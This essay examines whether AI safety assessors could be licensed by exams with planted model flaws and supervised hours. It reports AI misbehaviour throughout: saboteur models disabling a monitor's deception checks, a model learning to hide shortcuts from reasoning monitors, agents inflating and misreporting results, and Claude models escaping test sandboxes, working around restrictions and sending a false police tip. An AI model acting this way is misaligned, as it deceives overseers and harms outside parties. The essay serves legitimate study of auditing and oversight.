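Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three could study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data for suspicious documents, used trick prompts to get information out of the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

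The fourth team may have been less skilled, but its limited access is the more likely explanation. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes AI systems that audit other models, found that tools for searching the training data and studying the model's internal workings were key to solving the same puzzle. An examiner would therefore have to give every candidate the same access. The certificate should also record what that access was, since someone who passed with full access may have only a chat window on the job.

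A smaller experiment looks more like an exam. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models in about 700 scenarios, producing roughly 2,100 transcripts. One human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

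The auditor classified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time, or 10% if they knew there were three saboteurs. So the result was probably not luck, but the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In one transcript, a model whose job was to fix a crashing safety monitor simply switched off the monitor's checks for deception.

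The harmless models matter because without them a candidate could pass by declaring every model dangerous. An assessor who did that at work would delay safe products and teach people to ignore the warnings. The two harmless models here had some worrying quirks, including a false report by one of them, but the auditor still put the chance that they were saboteurs below 50%.

Neither experiment shows that such a test can separate good assessors from poor ones. The auditor in the sabotage study was Samuel Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, and no beginner took the test for comparison. Before using planted flaws to license anyone, examiners would need to test people of widely different ability and check that the experts did much better.

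### How many models should a candidate examine?

A test with only a few models would let through many weak candidates. Suppose every model is equally difficult, and a strong candidate finds a planted flaw 90% of the time, an average candidate 75% and a weak candidate 60%. The table shows how often each would pass if the pass mark were 80%.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Passes by finding 4 of 5 | Passes by finding 16 of 20 |
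|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 75% | 63% | 41% |
| 60% | 34% | 5% |

On a test with five models, about a third of weak candidates pass. With 20 models, only 5% do, and strong candidates pass slightly more often. Retakes widen the gap between the two tests. A weak candidate who took the five-model test three times, with new models each time, would have a 71% chance of passing at least once, compared with about 15% for the 20-model test.

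Neither version reliably sorts candidates near the pass mark. An exam with twenty models can separate people who find 90% of flaws from people who find 60%, but the result for someone who finds 75% is still close to a coin toss. A 90-question electrician's exam has the same problem, though less severely.

Real models also vary a lot in how hard they are to assess. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted flaws, one for each pairing of 14 hidden behaviours with four combinations of training methods. One model flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally. The researchers had an AI agent examine each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

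Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but it identified the one that agrees with users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64. Success also varied with the training method, from 51% on the easiest kind of model to 22% on the hardest, averaged over the tools. Two equally skilled candidates could therefore get very different results if one drew the harder models.

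Examiners could deal with this by having AI agents try each new model first, much as PSI includes unscored trial questions in electricians' exams. If agents found one flaw nearly every time and another almost never, the examiners would know not to treat the two as equally hard to find. This would be only a rough guide, because agents sometimes get stuck on things a person would find easy.

An exam would need stricter marking than *AuditBench*, which let the agent make ten guesses about each flaw and counted a success if any of them was right. That rule is reasonable for comparing tools, but a candidate who memorised the 14 public behaviours and wrote down any ten would be right 71% of the time without examining the model. Examiners would need secret flaws and should probably accept only one or two answers. They would also have to decide how to mark a candidate who found a genuine fault that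 nobody had planted, which can easily happen because the researchers didn't remove the original model's own quirks.

### What would it cost?

Reported audit times differ so much that the exam could take a day or several months. The sabotage study's auditor spent up to two hours on five models, using transcripts an agent had already produced. The teams in the hidden-aim study had three days for one model. The costs below assume an eight-hour day and an illustrative rate of $100 an hour for one candidate's time.

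| Pace | Five models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours for every five models | 2 hours, $200 | 8 hours, $800 |
| Three days for each model | 15 days, $12,000 | 60 days, $48,000 |

Few people could spend 60 working days on an exam. A real assessment may take even longer, since the EU Code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a serious risk, including test design.

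Examiners would also have to make the models. For each hidden behaviour in *AuditBench*, the researchers generated either 6,000 chat transcripts or 40,000 invented documents to train on. An AI model wrote the transcripts, so the human work was probably modest. Replacing the models would probably cost more, because a flaw is useless once candidates start describing it to one another. Anthropic notes that human auditors can't repeat the same game once they know the answer, so everyone who retook the exam would also need new flaws. A written question also loses value when it leaks, but it is far cheaper to replace.

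The most sensible exam would probably combine 20 quick audits over two days with one difficult audit lasting a week. The quick audits would make the score somewhat more reliable, and the long one would show whether the candidate could follow a weak clue for days without getting stuck on the wrong idea. Passing or failing a single long audit would be mostly luck, so the examiners should mark how the candidate worked as well as whether they found the flaw. Marking how candidates work would bring back the disagreements between assessors that make practical exams harder to mark than written ones.

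### Would finding planted flaws predict finding unknown ones?

The main objection to this kind of exam is that real flaws may be nothing like planted ones. A loose wire in an electrician's test bay is the same kind of fault as a loose wire in a house. But researchers plant a flaw in a model by briefly training it further on one narrow subject, whereas a real flaw may develop gradually over months of training on many subjects.

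This difference could make planted flaws easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that are fairly easy to detect. Candidates could learn to look for the traces that the examiners' methods leave behind, and so get very good at the exam without getting better at the job. The tools in *AuditBench* show how this might happen. With the best tool, the agent found 87% of the flaws in one group of models, but no tool improved the agent's results by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group.

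Candidates would also know that the exam probably included flaws for them to find. In a real audit there may be none, and the client may be hoping the auditor finds none. An exam can't easily test whether someone would keep looking under that pressure.

The flaws that matter most may also be the hardest to plant convincingly. Treutlein and colleagues warn that it would be much harder to catch a model that performed only slightly below its ability, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare its average performance over many tasks instead of searching for one incriminating transcript. A model might also detect that it was being tested and behave well until the audit ended.

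One reply is that methods that find planted flaws have also found real ones. An agent that Anthropic built to hold hundreds of probing conversations with a model found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tended to drift into. This is encouraging, but it comes from one agent and one family of models, and it doesn't show that a person who finds more planted flaws will find more real ones.

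Like an electrician's licence, the exam could certify minimum competence without predicting who will excel. Someone who has good tools and plenty of time but can't catch a model openly deleting files is very unlikely to catch one that hides its sabotage. Failing would therefore be strong evidence against a candidate, while passing would be much weaker evidence in their favour. That would justify using the exam to exclude people, provided nobody treated a pass as proof that the models its holder approved were safe.

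Examiners could also make the test more realistic by including models with accidental flaws. Developers sometimes find a flaw in an early version of a model and fix it before release, and they could lend those early versions to examiners. Developers might be reluctant to share them, and there may not be many, but even two or three among the 20 models would help. If candidates who did well on the planted flaws also did well on the accidental ones, the main objection would be much weaker.

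As with electricians, a licensing body could check the exam by comparing scores with later results. For AI assessors, those results would be the serious faults that came to light after release in the models each had examined. This would be the strongest check, but it would take years, and the sample would be small because very few people assess frontier models. Assessors would also have different access to the models, which would affect what they found.

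### Candidates with AI help

AI can already pass difficult written exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Later researchers questioned whether this score was in the top 10% of candidates, as claimed, but not whether it was a pass. Models have improved a lot since then, and multiple-choice questions about AI governance are probably easier than the bar exam.

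An unsupervised written exam taken at home would prove very little, because anyone could copy the answers from a chatbot. Supervised test centres, like the ones electricians use, largely prevent cheating. A harder question is why assessors should memorise facts that an AI system could supply in seconds at work. The best reason is that they need to know enough to notice when the system is wrong, so the exam should require candidates to find the mistake in an evaluation more often than to define a term.

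Banning AI from the practical exam would make less sense, since assessors use it in their jobs. In the sabotage study, the agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was hard to find among thousands of transcripts. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An exam could measure how well candidates find evidence that the agent's report misses.

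Agents working alone have had mixed results, though most of the published figures come from models that are now well behind the best:

| Test | Result without a human auditor |
|---|---|
| Hidden-aim puzzle, one agent (2025) | Solved 13% of the time |
| Same puzzle, with findings from many agents combined (2025) | Solved 42% of the time |
| *AuditBench*, chat only (2026) | Found the flaw 35.5% of the time |
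| *AuditBench*, with the best tool (2026) | Found the flaw 58% of the time |
| Sabotage study (2026) | Exposed one of three saboteurs |

Anthropic's single agent often failed because it fixated on its first idea, and combining the work of many agents helped correct this. The *AuditBench* agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Stronger agents would probably do better on all of these tests.

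Examiners should therefore give every candidate the same agent, measure how well it does alone, and set the pass mark clearly above that. They would have to repeat the measurement whenever they upgraded the agent. If a new agent could find 90% of the planted flaws by itself, a candidate who copied its answers would pass the 20-model test 96% of the time. The examiners would then need flaws that the agent usually missed. If they couldn't make any that skilled people still found, the exam would no longer show what a human assessor adds, and testing the agent would be more useful.

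## Could supervised hours grade AI safety engineers?

People who work on AI safety come from doctoral study, other technical jobs or short fellowships, which are the closest thing the field has to an apprenticeship. They don't log hours towards a grade. Months of supervised work can show how someone behaves when nobody is testing them, which a two-day exam can't. But the number of hours would be weak evidence of skill, because the work changes quickly and many mistakes never come to light.

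### How people enter the field

A doctorate is the slowest route and usually takes about five years. The EU's code of practice lists a relevant doctorate among the suitable backgrounds for model evaluators. As in an apprenticeship, a supervisor follows the student's work for years. But the student works on a narrow question, and a student who chose one in 2021 did so before ChatGPT existed.

Developers also hire engineers and researchers directly and train them on the job, much as AI auditing firms train their own auditors.

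MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs beginners with established researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far, and has moved to three cohorts a year. Applicants don't need experience in AI safety, but they go through several rounds of selection, starting with written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental research may then take a coding assessment of three to five hours and a test of "research taste", roughly the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Finally, mentors rank the people they want, often after interviews and tasks of their own.

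Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and doesn't require a doctorate or any experience in machine learning. Anthropic designed the pilot for 10 to 15 people but has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic. MATS has 631 alumni, and 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

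These are good results for a careers programme, but they don't show how much the fellows learned. Both programmes choose promising people who already want these jobs, and some would have got them anyway. MATS could find out more by following the applicants it narrowly rejected.

The fellowships also train people mainly to do research, and a published paper doesn't show that its author can keep a safety filter working. But the two jobs overlap. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to use only a handful of examples to block whole classes of attack on a model's safeguards, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on some of its released models.

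### Counting the hours

A 12-week fellowship takes about 480 hours, based on the 40-hour weeks used in the table. That is 6% of the 8,000 hours an electrician needs in Utah, and less than the 576 hours a Utah apprentice spends in class.

| Route | Length | Hours | Share of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 400 | 5% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 480 | 6% |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | About 690 | 9% |
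| MATS, 12 weeks plus the shortest extension | About 9 months | About 1,520 | 19% |
| MATS, 12 weeks plus the longest extension | About 15 months | About 2,560 | 32% |
| Utah journeyperson | 4 years | 8,000 | 100% |
| Doctorate | About 5 years | About 10,000 | 125% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the fellows because many arrive with years of experience in mathematics or programming, while an apprentice electrician may spend weeks pulling cable through ceilings.

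Fellows get less supervision than their total hours suggest. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, or 12 hours out of 480. Some mentors give two or three times as much, and a research manager also meets most fellows weekly. On a commercial electrical job in Utah, by contrast, the supervisor has to be on the same site.

Fellows also become independent much sooner. About three-quarters of them continue into a 6-to-12-month extension, when MATS expects them to work with a high degree of autonomy. A Utah apprentice can't work alone for even a day until the fourth year. Early independence is reasonable in research, where a bad experiment mostly wastes computing time, but it would be much riskier for someone who maintains the safeguards on a model that millions of people use.

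A licensing board could copy how MATS decides which fellows get an extension. MATS considers both the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, so the mentor's support alone isn't enough. An electrician's employer signs for the hours without any such review. But MATS accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, so either most of them do good work or the review isn't very demanding.

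### What would four years of experience be worth?

If a licensing board had adopted the electricians' four-year rule when ChatGPT appeared, on 30 November 2022, someone who began training that day would have qualified on 30 November 2026. An electrician who trained over the same period saw one new edition of the electrical code, while the AI trainee would have started on a chatbot that answered questions and finished on agents that can plan and run their own experiments.

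The pace also seems to be increasing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

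If AI changed at the old pace during the trainee's first three years and at double that pace in the fourth, the fourth year brought two-fifths of all the change. METR's estimate of the new pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even at 1.4 times the old pace, the fourth year would account for nearly a third of the change. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

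Engineers' own work has also changed. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that the vast majority of people Clark meets at frontier developers and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

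Some early experience would therefore count for little today. An engineer who spent 2023 writing test code by hand, or collecting phrases that tricked one chatbot, would have practised skills that few employers now need.

Knowledge of how models mislead people has stayed useful for longer. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, who found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. That fault is still hard to catch. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent using ordinary chat usually missed the model that agrees with mistaken users. Someone who worked on the 2023 study would probably still have an advantage in finding it.

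A board could count only recent work, but it would have to lower the required total. At 2,000 hours a year, an 8,000-hour requirement takes four years to meet, so the board has to accept some work that old. Recording the type of work would be more useful. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are a rough first attempt, but a similar list for safety work, updated every year, could help a board decide which old hours had lost their value.

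### When practice makes people better

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people's intuition. Daniel Kahneman mostly studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied skilled people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience builds real skill only when the situation contains reliable clues and people have a chance to learn them. A children's nurse can learn to recognise a dangerously ill baby, because such babies show early signs and the nurse sees many of them. A stock trader gains much less from experience, because public information contains few reliable clues to how a share will perform.

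The number of hours is therefore a poor guide to skill. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* concludes that the quality of practice probably matters more than the quantity, and that people need plenty of accurate feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

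Much of an electrician's work meets these conditions. An apprentice who wires a circuit badly may see the breaker trip within seconds, and an inspector may find other faults a few weeks later. A loose connection might not overheat for six years, which is too late for the apprentice to learn from it, but a supervisor can find it the same day by tugging on the wire.

AI safety work varies much more:

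| Task | When the engineer might learn of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Tuning a filter and running it on labelled sample requests | Within hours, if the labels are right |
| Predicting a test result before running the test | Within days |
| Deciding that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack | Months after release, if someone uses it for one |
| Deciding that a model behaved well for the right reasons, and not because it detected the test | Possibly never |
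| Deciding that a safety margin is large enough | Possibly never |

Learning from experience is especially hard when disasters are rare. Suppose an engineer approves ten models, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. There is about an 82% chance that none of them does, so the engineer would probably finish with a perfect record and a lot of confidence, without having learned whether the approvals were sound.

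Even experts with access to private data can still disagree about a judgement months after it was made. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A trainee who watched Anthropic make that decision would have nothing like an electrician's tripped breaker to show which side was right.

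Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-20th-century doctor who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing between patients, which gave them the disease and made the hunches seem right. A safety engineer could make a similar mistake by retraining a model until a monitor stops raising alarms. If the model has only learned to avoid the monitor, the engineer will mistake the lack of alarms for success.

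Someone can also be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein note that financial auditors may be good at judging hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. An AI assessor might likewise become very good at checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised but remain poor at noticing that a model was hiding an ability. A single grade based on total hours would not distinguish between these skills.

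Employers can supply some of the missing feedback. Engineers could write down what they expect before each test, and when they audit models with planted flaws, they would learn within days whether they were right. They could also forecast slower developments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Trainees who write down such expectations can later see how far off they were and look for the reason.

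### Who would supervise the first cohort?

A rule that only licensed engineers may supervise beginners can't work at first because nobody has a licence yet. Regulators usually deal with this by grandfathering, which means giving existing practitioners the new credential without making them meet all the entry requirements. Texas did this for experienced software engineers, whereas Britain gave its security testers extra time but still made them earn their new titles.

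Britain's approach would suit AI better. A four-year rule would exclude all of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows unless they had done relevant work before the fellowship, since the earliest started less than two years ago. Exempting people with long experience from every requirement would reward them for hours in which they may have learned little. A board could instead waive the hours requirement for the first supervisors but still make them pass a practical exam. The best-qualified examiners would mostly be candidates too, but an exam with planted flaws would reduce this problem, because whoever plants a flaw knows the right answer.

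People in AI safety already go from learning to teaching quickly. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, then joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups of beginners. This took about three years, less time than an apprentice electrician in Utah usually needs to qualify.

Qualified supervisors are also concentrated in a few organisations. MATS gave its autumn 2026 cohort an "Anthropic Stream", in which one application covers all of the company's mentors. Of the thirteen alumni who describe their experience on MATS's home page, four had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Two of those four now lead safety organisations of their own. MATS presumably picked these alumni for their success, so they aren't a fair sample, but they show how far one supervisor's habits, good or bad, can spread.

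If a licence required hours signed by a licensed supervisor, a few developers could largely decide who entered the profession, including the outside assessors who would later examine them. A trainee who needed Anthropic's signature would have good reason not to criticise Anthropic's safety work. An apprentice electrician who falls out with one contractor can usually find another, but a trainee who wants to work on frontier models has only a handful of developers to choose from.

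A licensing board should still count hours worked at AI developers, because developers have the newest models and the safeguards that protect them. It could require some training elsewhere, for example at METR, a university or Britain's AI Security Institute. Those organisations would need money for more supervisors, and they would be competing with developers to hire them.

### When AI agents do the junior work

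Apprentice electricians learn by doing simple jobs first, but AI agents now do many of the simple jobs in AI development. Clark reports that engineers increasingly use AI to test and check code as well as to write it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that agents have made the most progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Beginners also learn fastest from these tasks, because they soon see their mistakes. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to give agents the work that would best train beginners.

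Agents can't yet fully replace a junior employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

They also need careful checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a model-training method that would match a recent human invention they hadn't seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips. After the researchers adjusted for running time and for work outside the task, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 had achieved no improvement.

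Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show they recognised that this was misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully.

Picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If a method's score typically varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method does nothing. A beginner who has run the same experiment ten times would probably be suspicious of a 1.5-point gain, but someone who has only read agents' write-ups might not be.

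A beginner who works with AI agents becomes a kind of supervisor on the first day. State laws that set a ratio usually let one electrician oversee between one and three apprentices, but there is no similar limit on how many agents an engineer can run. If an engineer runs 20 agents and each finishes one task an hour, the agents produce 160 results in an eight-hour day. An engineer who spent the whole day checking them would have three minutes for each.

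It would make more sense to require a minimum amount of checking than to limit the number of agents, such as a full review of anything that changes a safeguard and a random sample of the rest. A limit would be easy to write, but some agents produce far more work than others. Agreement among several agents shouldn't count as a check, because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, while three apprentices will usually make different ones.

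Agents also make hours harder to count. An engineer who directs five agents for eight hours has worked for eight hours, not 40, and may have spent most of them waiting. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers, its records of time per task were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. An employer filling in a form probably can't measure working time more reliably than those researchers did.

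A training log could instead record which results the trainee checked and which errors they found. The supervisor could add a few results with known errors to the agents' work and see whether the trainee noticed.

Trainees would also need to do some experiments without agents, so they learn what normal results look like. MATS already bans applicants from using AI to write their applications unless a particular test or form allows it. A similar rule for part of the training would slow the work, and a developer racing to release a model would be tempted to drop it.

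## Which AI safety failures could a personal credential prevent?

Most of the best-documented AI safety failures of late 2026 came from a missing check, an unsettled scientific question or a company's control over what its critics could publish. Unqualified staff seem to have played little part. An exam would have done little to prevent these failures, though some of the duties that come with a licence might have helped.

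### Three conditions

A test of knowledge can prevent a failure only if someone had already worked out what to do, the person doing the job did not know it, and a person who did know it would have had the authority to act.

An electrician's mistake can easily meet all three conditions. Suppose an untrained installer fits a 50-ampere main switch in a small house, not knowing that the code requires 100. A licensed electrician would have known the rule and bought the bigger switch without asking anyone. But if a licensed electrician knew the rule and picked up the wrong box, a harder exam wouldn't have prevented the mistake, though an inspector might have caught it.

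A licence may also prevent some failures that don't meet the conditions, because its holders can face penalties for breaching their duties and can cite those duties to refuse an order. For these failures, the argument for licensing depends much more on the duties than on the exam.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the model had partly learned not to mention them.

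Researchers had warned since at least 2025 that punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. Google presents the run as an example of why it doesn't do this on purpose, so whoever set up the run would probably have answered an exam question about this risk correctly. An engineer who spotted the mistake could presumably have stopped the training.

Electricians all know to cut the power before touching a wire, but many employers also require them to padlock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. Google's equivalent would be software that blocks a training run if the penalty can affect the model's reasoning. It would guard against this kind of slip by tired experts as well as beginners.

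An engineer's skill could still have made a difference after the mistake. An experienced engineer ought to be suspicious when visible cheating suddenly falls by 61%. Examiners could give candidates that figure and ask what they would check next.

### Tests that reached real websites

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The earliest incident was in April, and neither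 company noticed the open connection until July.

Any competent security tester knows how to check whether a machine can reach the internet, and the check takes about a minute. Anthropic accepts that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped. Either company could have done this, and each may have assumed that the other had.

Reading transcripts afterwards would have been a poor substitute for checking the network first, which was far easier. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of opening any of the six, however skilled they were, though other transcripts might have revealed the open connection less dramatically.

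In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder cases, in which the models worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted a form when they shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

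In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October 2026 reports in Fortune and The Business Times.

A licence could require its holder to report such incidents quickly, as the EU's code of practice requires companies to do for serious ones. But if most of the two months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, a personal duty to report it would have saved very little time, and better monitoring would have saved more.

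A test by Britain's AI Security Institute went wrong for a different reason. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access. This was standard in its hacking tests at the time, though it no longer is, so an exam written that spring might well have marked the choice as correct.

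The models' own behaviour also contributed. Across its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was sometimes willing to do harm to finish a task. No examiner could have asked for a reliable fix for either problem, because nobody has one.

Anthropic has since changed its systems more than its hiring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also found several other badly configured test environments that models had made use of, though without compromising any outside systems. Anthropic employs many specialists and still made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so their qualifications are probably not the problem.

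### A setup error in a British hacking test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

This error doesn't seem to have hurt anyone, but it makes the result harder to interpret because the extra access may have helped the models break in. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. The institute may well be right, since nobody had deliberately planted a way into the network and both models did original security research. Only repeating the test without the extra access would show how much the error mattered.

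The institute's staff surely knew how to set a model's starting access, so this looks like another slip that a second reviewer might have caught. A credential could have more effect on what an assessor does after finding such an error. The institute disclosed its error, but a private firm that wants more work from the same developer might be tempted to leave out an error that makes the firm look careless.

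Britain's security testers must list in their reports any restrictions the customer imposed. A similar rule could require AI assessors to report their own setup errors. Examiners could also plant an error in a practice evaluation and see who finds it and who reports it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

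METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its November review, it said that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

The public statement was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap. An electrician whose meter reads 19.7 amperes but may be off by several shouldn't tell a customer that the circuit carries less than 20 without mentioning the possible error.

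Better-qualified staff couldn't have settled the true figure, because researchers don't yet agree how to measure it. METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast.

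The wording is a separate problem. More training wouldn't have improved the public version, because whoever wrote the private one knew how uncertain the estimate was. A licensed signatory might have improved it if professional rules had barred public summaries from sounding more certain than the private analysis behind them, and if the signatory had had the power to hold back the report.

METR found the gap because it could read both versions, and its staff needed no licence to do so. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

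### Who can veto the assessor?

Even an excellent assessor may need the developer's permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

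Anthropic used its power to redact METR's larger study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and perhaps even good for safety. But Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A developer's veto over a review can influence it even if the developer never uses it, because the reviewer may want to be invited back. An assessor who refuses to accept a veto can also lose the job to one who will. If every licensed assessor had to refuse, developers couldn't shop around for a licensed assessor who would accept. Financial auditors work under a similar rule, which prevents clients from rewriting an audit opinion they dislike.

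This is one of the better arguments for a credential, though legislators could ban such vetoes without licensing anyone, and developers could give them up voluntarily. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for their future work with Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

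OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an earlier statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), it accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI didn't specify what the information was.

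Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

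The letter also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) opens with this concern about a "chilling" effect.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can share information for a good reason and still break a sensible policy. But neither side suggests that the researchers were bad at their jobs. Korbak and Balesni are listed first on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which warned that developers could lose the ability to oversee models by reading their reasoning. Google's misplaced penalty shows one way this can happen.

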